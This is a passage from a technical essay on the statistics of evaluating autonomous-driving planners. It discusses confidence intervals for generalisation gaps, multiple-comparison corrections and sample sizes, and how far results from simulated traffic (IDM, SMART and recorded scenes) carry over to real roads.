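With several training runs, it is better to calculate the gap separately for each trained planner and put those gaps into the t formula. Suppose five trained planners lose 12, 20, 15, 31 and 17 points (invented numbers). The average loss is 19 points and the standard deviation is 7.3, so the interval is 19 ± 9, or about 10 to 28. This method accounts for any correlation between a planner's scores on the two roads.

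Most papers publish only the averages. C-TRAIL's highway success rate was 88.3 ± 1.6% on the seen configuration and 86.8 ± 6.0% on the unseen one, according to Cui and colleagues. If the two estimates are independent, their variances add, as Altman and Bland explain, and so do the squares of the half-widths:

half-width = √(1.6² + 6.0²) = 6.2

C-TRAIL's success rate therefore changed by −1.5 ± 6.2 points, a range from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 4.7. The data are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of 7 points, which is nearly as large as DiLu's 9.1-point loss on the same roads.

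The two estimates may not be independent, because the same five seeds probably produced both. The half-width could be as small as 4.4 points if seeds that did well on one road also did well on the other, or as large as 7.6 if they did badly on the other. The interval includes zero in either case. Publishing the five seed-by-seed differences would let readers calculate the actual interval.

### Comparing two planners' gaps

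Many papers claim that one planner generalises better than another. This is a claim about the difference between two gaps, so testing each gap separately doesn't establish it. In the LORD study, GRAD's drop on the hardest road is significant by Fisher's test (p = 0.04), and the video version's is not (p = 0.23). The difference between their gaps is 18 points, but combining the two intervals as before gives a range from −19 to +50 points, so we can't tell which planner lost more.

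The mistake is also common in biology. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that needed to test whether a treatment affects males and females differently, and found that only 29% did so. The most common substitute was to point out that one sex had a significant effect and the other did not.

C-TRAIL's results allow a similar check in six scenarios. The comparison here is with LangMPC, another planner that uses a language model. The table shows how many points each lost between the seen and unseen versions of a scenario, with half-widths that assume independent estimates:

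| Scenario | LangMPC's loss | C-TRAIL's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 9.3 ± 4.3 | 1.5 ± 6.2 | 7.8 ± 7.6 |
| Merge | 6.9 ± 5.3 | 1.6 ± 4.4 | 5.3 ± 6.9 |
| Roundabout | 7.0 ± 5.5 | 0.9 ± 4.4 | 6.1 ± 7.0 |
| Intersection | 6.6 ± 5.2 | 2.1 ± 4.5 | 4.5 ± 6.9 |
| Recorded highway | 9.2 ± 4.9 | 2.5 ± 6.6 | 6.7 ± 8.2 |
| Recorded roundabout | 7.6 ± 6.0 | 1.4 ± 4.9 | 6.2 ± 7.8 |

LangMPC's loss is significant in every scenario, while C-TRAIL's is not significant in any. The difference between the two losses is barely significant on the highway and not significant in the other scenarios.

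C-TRAIL lost less in all six scenarios, by 6.1 points on average. If the six differences are independent, the interval around that average is ±3.0 points, and C-TRAIL's advantage is clear. If the same seeds did unusually well or badly in every scenario, the interval could be as wide as ±7.4 points, which would include zero. The results favour C-TRAIL, but telling how strongly would require seed-level data, and only averages were published.

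### Many comparisons in one table

At the usual 5% threshold, one in twenty comparisons between equally good planners comes out significant by chance. The main results table for C-TRAIL has 36 p-values, one for each of three scores in six scenarios, seen and unseen. If C-TRAIL were no better than its rivals and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%.

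The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. All 36 p-values are below 0.05, and 26 are below the stricter threshold, including all 12 for success rate. The other ten are all for displacement errors. C-TRAIL's higher success rate therefore remains statistically significant after the correction. But these p-values are for its lead over other planners within each setting, so they don't show whether its performance drops less than theirs when the setting changes.

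Choosing a winner after seeing the results also makes the p-value too small. LORD has three versions, and the video version is singled out on the hardest road because it did best there. Correcting for the three versions raises the p-value of its comparison with GRAD from 0.26 to 0.78.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) deals with both problems. It compares its candidate policies on scenarios that were not used to choose them, and widens its bounds according to the number of candidates tested. Khanzada and Kwon instead report their p-values only as descriptive, because they have five seeds and several baselines. Their four main comparisons would still pass a Bonferroni correction, though one has a p-value of 0.012, just under the threshold of 0.0125.

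### How many drives a test needs

For two frozen planners with success rates p₁ and p₂ and separate test drives, the number of drives per planner is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold. The drives needed depend heavily on the size of the difference:

| True success rates | Drives per planner |
|---|---|
| 82% and 59% (as measured for LORD's video version and GRAD) | 55 |
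| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |

Comparing planners takes more trials when success rates are near 50%, where outcomes vary most. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per planner. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences below 10 points, but 100 is too few for unpaired tests. With 100 drives per planner and success rates near 50%, the confidence interval for the difference is about ±14 points.

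Testing both planners on the same scenario seeds can reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a gap. Two planners that succeed in 90% and 85% of drives would have different outcomes on about 22% of seeds if their results were independent. If their outcomes differ on only 11%, McNemar's test needs about 340 seeds instead of 690.

Comparing two gaps takes many more drives, because each of the four success rates adds its own uncertainty. If one planner's success rate falls from 90% to 85% and another's falls from 90% to 80%, detecting the 5-point difference between their gaps takes about 1,470 drives per planner on each road. At two seconds per drive, a small network could finish its 2,940 drives across both roads in under two hours. C-TRAIL, at about eight minutes per 30-decision drive, would need 16 days.

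When crashes are rare, precision depends mainly on the number of crashes. *MOVER* also compared versions of its planner on recorded scenes, checking each version for collisions 15,357 times. The best version had 18 collisions and the baseline had 29. If both were equally safe, each of the 47 collisions would be equally likely to come from either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur 14% of the time. *MOVER* notes that even this calculation overstates the evidence, because one bad moment can produce several collisions and neighbouring moments belong to the same scene.

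All these numbers apply to particular trained planners, not to training methods.

### Configurations that nobody sampled

Running more drives on five lanes at density 3 narrows the interval for that configuration, but the planner's success rate on six lanes, or on five lanes at density 4, remains unknown. Every interval above treats the configurations as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between configurations.

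In principle, researchers could treat the unseen configurations as a sample. DiLu's test has two, on which GRAD lost 6 and 35 points in the LORD study. The t interval for the average loss over two configurations, with its multiplier of 12.7, runs from −166 to +207 points, which covers every possible value. The calculation also assumes that the configurations were drawn at random, but Wen and colleagues chose them.

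A researcher who wants an interval for unseen configurations in general could specify a range, such as two to six lanes and 10 to 30 vehicles per lane-kilometre, and draw 20 configurations from it at random. Bootstrapping whole configurations would then give an interval for the average gap over the range. The rule of three also applies, in its exact form because 20 is small. If the planner's true gap stayed below 10 points in all 20 configurations, up to 14% of the range could still have gaps of 10 points or more. The interval would not extend to seven-lane roads, or to drivers who follow a different formula from the simulator's.

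## What simulated shifts say about real roads

Suppose researchers confirm GRAD's collapse on five crowded lanes, with many drives and repeated training runs. To conclude that GRAD would also do worse on a busy five-lane motorway, they still have to assume that:

- real drivers respond to the ego vehicle much as the simulated ones do
- the result survives real road layouts, with their curves, junctions and pedestrians
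- the car detects what the simulator would have listed, and carries out the manoeuvre the planner chose
- crash rates in the simulator have some known relation to crash rates on roads

The assumption about drivers is the easiest to check, because a researcher can swap the simulated drivers and leave everything else alone.

### Swapping the simulated drivers

An IDM car sets its speed by the car ahead in its own lane. If the ego vehicle starts to merge from the next lane, the IDM car doesn't react until the ego vehicle is in front of it, and then it brakes, often hard. A human driver would usually notice earlier and might slow down to make room or speed up to close the gap.

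Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, measured how much this matters in nuPlan, whose simulator starts each 15-second scene from recorded traffic. nuPlan scores a planner from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort and safety margins, and gives 0 if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. They replaced the IDM cars with cars driven by SMART, a model trained on recorded driving. SMART divides motion into half-second pieces and predicts each car's next piece from the traffic around it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Over eight seconds, SMART cars strayed an average of 0.75 metres from the recorded cars' paths, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars.

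On 1,090 ordinary scenes, twelve of the thirteen planners scored 2 to 8 points lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. The planners' order hardly changed on these scenes, although Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic distorts rankings. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.99 for the ordinary scenes and 0.98 for 280 harder ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

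The results changed with traffic density. Hagedorn and colleagues tested this on 30 scenes from interPlan, a set of altered nuPlan scenes that Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* The route in each of the 30 scenes requires a lane change, and cars are at most 100, 50 or 33 metres apart along each lane. That is at least about 10, 20 or 30 vehicles per lane-kilometre, so the busiest scenes are about as dense as DiLu's hardest configuration.

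The table gives the average score of all thirteen planners and the individual scores of three. CaRL was trained with reinforcement learning in nuPlan's IDM traffic, PlanCNN was trained by imitation, and PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner that won the competition.

| Planner | IDM, low density | IDM, medium | IDM, high | SMART, low density | SMART, medium | SMART, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
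| Average of 13 | 45 | 44 | 49 | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| CaRL | 63 | 38 | 66 | 69 | 49 | 29 |
| PlanCNN | 46 | 68 | 61 | 56 | 12 | 0 |

Tripling the density did no visible harm in IDM traffic, but it cut the average score by more than 40% in SMART traffic. Anyone who had run the density test with IDM cars alone would have concluded that these planners cope well with crowded roads. The planners' rankings in the two kinds of traffic also became less similar as density rose, with a rank correlation of 0.85 at low density, 0.56 at medium and 0.44 at high.

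With only ten scenes at each density, a single failure can move a score by several points. Part of the fall also comes from harder scenes, since Hagedorn and colleagues found that lane changes in the densest traffic were often infeasible. PDM-Closed can't change lanes at all, and it scores 62 in IDM traffic by staying safely in its lane. Even so, CaRL's fall from 66 to 29 should worry anyone who trains planners in highway-env, since those planners also learn among IDM cars.

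SMART is only one model of how people drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in eight kinds of traffic: IDM cars, SMART cars, replayed recordings, copies of a self-play planner, and a second self-play planner set to drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles. The scenes came from Waymo's recordings, 1,000 with the most interaction between vehicles and another 1,000 chosen at random.

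The self-play planner learned to drive among copies of itself and almost never caused a collision with them. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close the gap.

In the interactive scenes, excluding a hybrid that Distelzweig and colleagues built themselves, the four planners ranked in the same order in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. In the random scenes, PDM-Closed came first in four kinds of traffic and the self-play planner in the other four, so the choice of traffic could determine which planner won.

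One natural response to these problems is to train planners in the most realistic traffic available. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, using eight driver models in highway-env. They fitted six to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and the other two accelerated at random. They trained three DQN planners among each kind of driver, then tested every planner among all eight kinds, with the six fitted models refitted to different recordings.

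In IDM traffic, the planner trained among IDM cars earned an average reward of 26.9, less than planners trained among five other kinds of driver earned there. Three of the eight driver models were neural networks fitted to recordings, and they crashed in 45 to 63% of their simulated drives. Planners trained among them still held up better in rule-based traffic than planners trained in rule-based traffic did among the neural networks. None of the usual measures of resemblance to human driving reliably predicted which traffic was best to train in. A test still needs realistic traffic if its result is to apply to roads, but a planner may learn more by training among worse drivers. Jiang and colleagues tested only against models, so it is unknown how any of these planners would perform among human drivers.

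### Matching the number of cars

Traffic engineers usually calibrate a simulator to a particular road, meaning that they adjust the simulated drivers until the output matches measurements. The cheapest measurement is the number of cars that pass a sensor, and it leaves out what a density test needs to know:

flow = density × speed

A lane that carries 1,500 cars an hour may hold 15 cars per kilometre at 100 km/h or 50 cars per kilometre at 30 km/h. A simulator can therefore match the hourly count but get the density, speed and gaps between cars wrong.

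*The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration methods on a 1.3-kilometre road with an on-ramp. The method that best matched the traffic counts had an average speed error of 18.1%. Another method matched the counts almost as well, within the variation between runs, but had a speed error of 5.2%. SUMO's default settings gave a speed error of 39.8%.

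This was the easy case because it covered eight minutes of traffic and used a simulation in place of the real road. On a four-mile stretch of the I-24 motorway in Tennessee, the calibrated simulations did not reproduce the stop-and-go waves at all. Those waves matter for planners because they force cars to brake hard in dense traffic, so a simulator without them leaves out much of what makes a crowded road dangerous.

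Hickert and colleagues argue that supposedly automatic methods depend on choices that researchers make by hand and rarely report, which is mostly what the "illusion" in the title refers to. Changing a single setting, such as the simulator's time step, by 10% could more than double the speed error. A paper that describes its traffic as calibrated should therefore report errors in speed and in the gaps between cars as well as in the counts, and list the settings it did not adjust.

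### Tests on recorded traffic

Recordings avoid the question of whether the traffic is realistic, at least until the planner does something the recorded driver didn't.

Chen and colleagues tested RESPOND on 53 lane changes from highD. For each one, they stopped the recording just before the lane change, gave RESPOND the scene and asked it for one action. Experts judged RESPOND's choice safer than the human driver's in 45 cases (84.9%), comparable in 5 and worse in 3.

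The choice of cases favours RESPOND. Chen and colleagues picked lane changes after which the car behind came within four seconds of a collision, so every human decision in the sample had already turned out badly. A planner that always stayed in its lane might also have scored well, and testing one would have shown how much of RESPOND's 84.9% comes from the selection. The experts also saw a video of what happened next, which RESPOND had no access to. When Chen and colleagues removed the numerical risk values from RESPOND's input, its share of safer decisions was still 72.6%, although its success rate in simulation fell from 70% to 50%.

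The scene ends with the chosen action, so the test can't show whether RESPOND would complete a whole drive safely.

Cui and colleagues report success rates above 83% for C-TRAIL on highD and on rounD, a set of recordings of German roundabouts. These rates are 15 to 18 percentage points higher than DiLu's.

Recordings like these have no setting for lane count or traffic density, but a researcher could still edit one to add or remove cars. Deleting cars is easy, but the remaining ones still follow their recorded paths, slowing down for vehicles that are no longer there. Adding cars means inventing their behavior, as interPlan does. Adding a lane would mean inventing a whole lane of traffic and changing the recorded cars' behavior so that they use it too. The practical alternative is to group recording sites by lane count, but the groups then also differ in location, speed limit and mix of vehicles.

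In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play planner called PHASE on invented traffic on 22 stretches of American motorway, each about 500 metres long. The traffic ranged from a few dozen fast vehicles to around 200 slow ones. They then tested PHASE, without further training, in 512 ten-second scenes from exiD, a set of German motorway recordings, using the recordings only as starting points. PHASE reached its goal without causing a collision in 96.3% of the scenes. An earlier self-play method trained on the same invented traffic succeeded in 26.6%, or 43.7% with PHASE's network design.

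That is a large gain on unfamiliar roads, and the varied density in training may have helped. But PHASE drove every vehicle in the scene after the first moment, so the test included no human reactions. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a self-play planner looks best in this kind of test. Qiu and colleagues built PHASE to supply traffic for other simulations, so driving among copies of itself is a fair test for that purpose.

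### Real maps and changed scenes

InterPlan was an early attempt to test whether high scores on recorded scenes were meaningful. Besides the lane changes, its 80 scenes include construction sites, crashed cars, parked vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road. PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan, the highest interPlan score of the eight planners. Because the scenes keep the real map, traffic density can change but the number of lanes can't. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) used interPlan's settings to build 80 new scenes, and anyone could use those settings to run one scene at several densities.

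Before building interPlan, Hallgarten and colleagues looked for hard cases among the ordinary scenes and found 51 where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation was at fault, for example because it started the car off the road or made an object appear right in front of it. In 8 more, the IDM cars drove in unrealistically unsafe ways, such as running a red light. So more than half of this strong planner's low scores were not evidence of how well it drives.

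In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further by testing planners in new cities. They converted drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenes, then ran five planners trained on nuPlan's American and Singaporean data. Each planner drove once among cars replaying their recorded paths and once among cars controlled by IDM.

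| Planner | nuPlan, replayed cars | New cities, replayed cars | nuPlan, IDM cars | New cities, IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 94 | 73 | 93 | 70 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 48 | 92 | 50 |
| PLUTO | 93 | 37 | 92 | 63 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 37 | 83 | 49 |
| PlanTF | 84 | 34 | 77 | 49 |
| Recorded human | 96 | 91 | 82 | 72 |

Four of the five planners scored within 4 points of one another on nuPlan's replayed scenes, but their scores were spread over 36 points in the new cities, so the test on familiar roads missed most of the difference between them. CaRL, the only planner trained by reinforcement learning, came first with both replayed and IDM traffic. PLUTO, an imitation planner with a rule-based correction step, came fourth with replayed traffic and second with IDM traffic.

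The bottom row is a check on the simulator. Canevaro and colleagues kept only scenes in which the recorded human caused no collision. When IDM cars replaced the recorded traffic, the same human paths led to at-fault collisions within 15 seconds in 22% of scenes. This shows how quickly IDM traffic departs from what the real drivers did. It isn't a crash rate, because a replayed human can't brake in response to the IDM cars.

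Under nuPlan's usual thresholds, the human recordings in the new cities scored only about 65, so Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of them. For example, a car can stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before it fails, instead of 0.3. Because the new-city scores use looser thresholds than the nuPlan scores, the true losses are probably larger. The 1,182 scenes are also not independent, because they come from overlapping 18-second windows, and several vehicles in one window can each be the ego vehicle of a separate scene. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,182 separate drives would be too narrow.

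The new cities differ from the old ones in layout, density, pedestrians and driving customs all at once. PDM-Closed scored 78 in San Francisco and 27 in Sindelfingen, but Canevaro and colleagues can't attribute the gap to any one of these factors and leave separating them to future work. Highway-env lets researchers change only the number of lanes, but its roads are synthetic.

### Perception, steering and driving habits

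In highway-env, the planner receives the exact position and speed of every car on its list. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, and it will sometimes miss a vehicle, place it a metre off or detect it late. More lanes and more traffic probably make these errors worse, because cars hide one another.

Late detection has the same effect as late braking, and a second's delay is more dangerous on a crowded road because the gaps are shorter. A simulation with perfect perception therefore understates the danger of dense traffic, even if it models the traffic correctly.

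Recorded scenes can contain perception errors. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a car the recording vehicle didn't detect is also missing from the simulation, so a planner that takes a different path may drive through space that was really occupied and register no collision. They used drone recordings partly for this reason.

The simulated car also executes every command exactly. Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to its acceleration and steering, each lasting about half a second, to roughly imitate crosswind or misaligned wheels. At the strongest level, on ordinary nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic, CaRL's score fell from 94 to 87, PDM-Closed's from 93 to 70 and PlanTF's from 84 to 43. These errors were large by design and don't copy any particular car. But planners that scored similarly with perfect control scored very differently without it. A test in highway-env can't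 show this difference because a controller inside the simulator handles the steering.

Drivers' habits may also change with the road. In highway-env, every simulated driver has a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds, regardless of lane count or traffic density. Hickert and colleagues note that the gap people want may depend on how heavy the traffic is as well as on their own preference. If drivers on a busy road accept a gap of 1 second, the IDM's desired distance at 22.5 m/s falls from about 44 metres to 32.5, and the density at which the traffic settles rises from 23 to 31 vehicles per lane-kilometre. Traffic in DiLu's hardest configuration spreads out after the start, but traffic made up of these drivers would stay packed for the whole drive.

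Wider real roads may also sort drivers by speed, with lorries on one side and the fastest cars on the other. In highway-env, each car starts in a random lane, so a planner can't learn which lanes usually carry fast traffic and isn't tested on it.

### Crashes that almost never happen

A planner that crashes in 1% of simulated drives is still far from safe. A 30-second drive at 25 m/s covers 750 metres, so the planner would crash once every 75 kilometres on average, or about once a day for someone with a long commute.

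The planners in these tests crash far more often than human drivers. On the easy four-lane road in the LORD study, GRAD crashed once in 17 drives of 930 metres on average, or once in 16 kilometres. PHASE had an at-fault collision in 0.7% of ten-second scenes, or about one for every 24 minutes of driving.

Suppose human drivers on a motorway crash about once in a million kilometres, which is roughly the right order of magnitude. By the rule of three, showing that a planner crashes no more often would take 3 million kilometres without a crash. A single test car would have to drive non-stop at 90 km/h for nearly four years, always on roads with the lane count and traffic density being tested.

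Simulation makes it feasible to cover this distance. Three million kilometres is 4 million drives of 750 metres, which a small network taking two seconds per drive could finish in about three months on one laptop. C-TRAIL, at eight minutes per drive, would need about 60 years. So many drives would give a narrow interval for the crash rate among the simulator's drivers, but that rate may be wrong for any real road.

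The simulated drivers are also unlikely to do the things that cause rare crashes. IDM doesn't model distraction or drifting out of a lane. Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART always choose the most probable next movement so that each scene would play out the same way every time. This excludes improbable movements. Sampling from SMART's predictions would restore some of them, but how often they occurred would depend on how well the model had learned events that are rare in its training data.

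### Rankings and failures

Researchers who use these tests can reasonably reply that they only need the simulator to rank planners correctly and expose failures they can fix. A simulator can do both even if its absolute numbers, such as crash rates, are wrong.

The evidence on whether planner rankings hold when the simulated traffic changes is mixed, and it is weakest in dense traffic, where it matters most for this kind of test. Replacing IDM cars with SMART cars left the order of thirteen planners almost unchanged on ordinary scenes, but in dense lane-change scenes the rankings under the two kinds of traffic matched only loosely. Large differences between planners are more likely to hold than small ones. CaRL led by more than 20 points among replayed cars in the new cities and stayed first among IDM cars, while the closely scored planners below it changed order.

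None of the simulation studies above put a planner in a real car, so none measured how well simulated scores agree with scores on a track or road, for lane count, density or anything else.

A study that did would run the same planners in both places and correlate the two sets of scores. It would need a good number of planners. For a correlation r measured on K planners, the approximate 95% interval comes from converting r to

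z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(K − 3), and converting back. With five planners, a measured correlation of 0.9 has an interval from about 0.1 to 0.99, which is compatible with almost no agreement. With thirteen planners, it runs from about 0.7 to 0.97.

The study would also have to change the lane count and density on the real road, and correlate the planners' drops in score as well as the scores themselves. Simulated and real scores can agree well because good planners do well everywhere, even if the simulator is wrong about which planners' scores drop most when a fifth lane is added. Crowding a track is expensive, since filling just 300 metres of five lanes at 32 vehicles per lane-kilometre takes 48 cars, each with a human or automated driver. Real crashes would be too rare and too dangerous to count, so the comparison would have to use near misses, hard braking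 and interventions by a safety driver.

The case for using simulated shifts to expose failures is stronger, because a failure only has to be possible on a real road, not common. GRAD, for example, brakes late. The braking needed to lose 10 m/s in 26 metres follows from physics, whatever formula controls the other cars, so a planner that waits two seconds before braking in the simulator would risk a crash on a motorway too. A researcher can search recordings such as highD for similar gaps and closing speeds, then stage the situation on a track with a soft dummy in place of the car ahead.

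Other simulated failures wouldn't pass that check, and the planner may have no fault that needs fixing. Hagedorn and colleagues found that when an IDM planner drives among IDM cars, neither side accounts for vehicles in the next lane, and some of the resulting collisions disappear when SMART drives the other cars. We also learn little from a crash if the drive began almost bumper to bumper, as some drives do in DiLu's hardest configuration.
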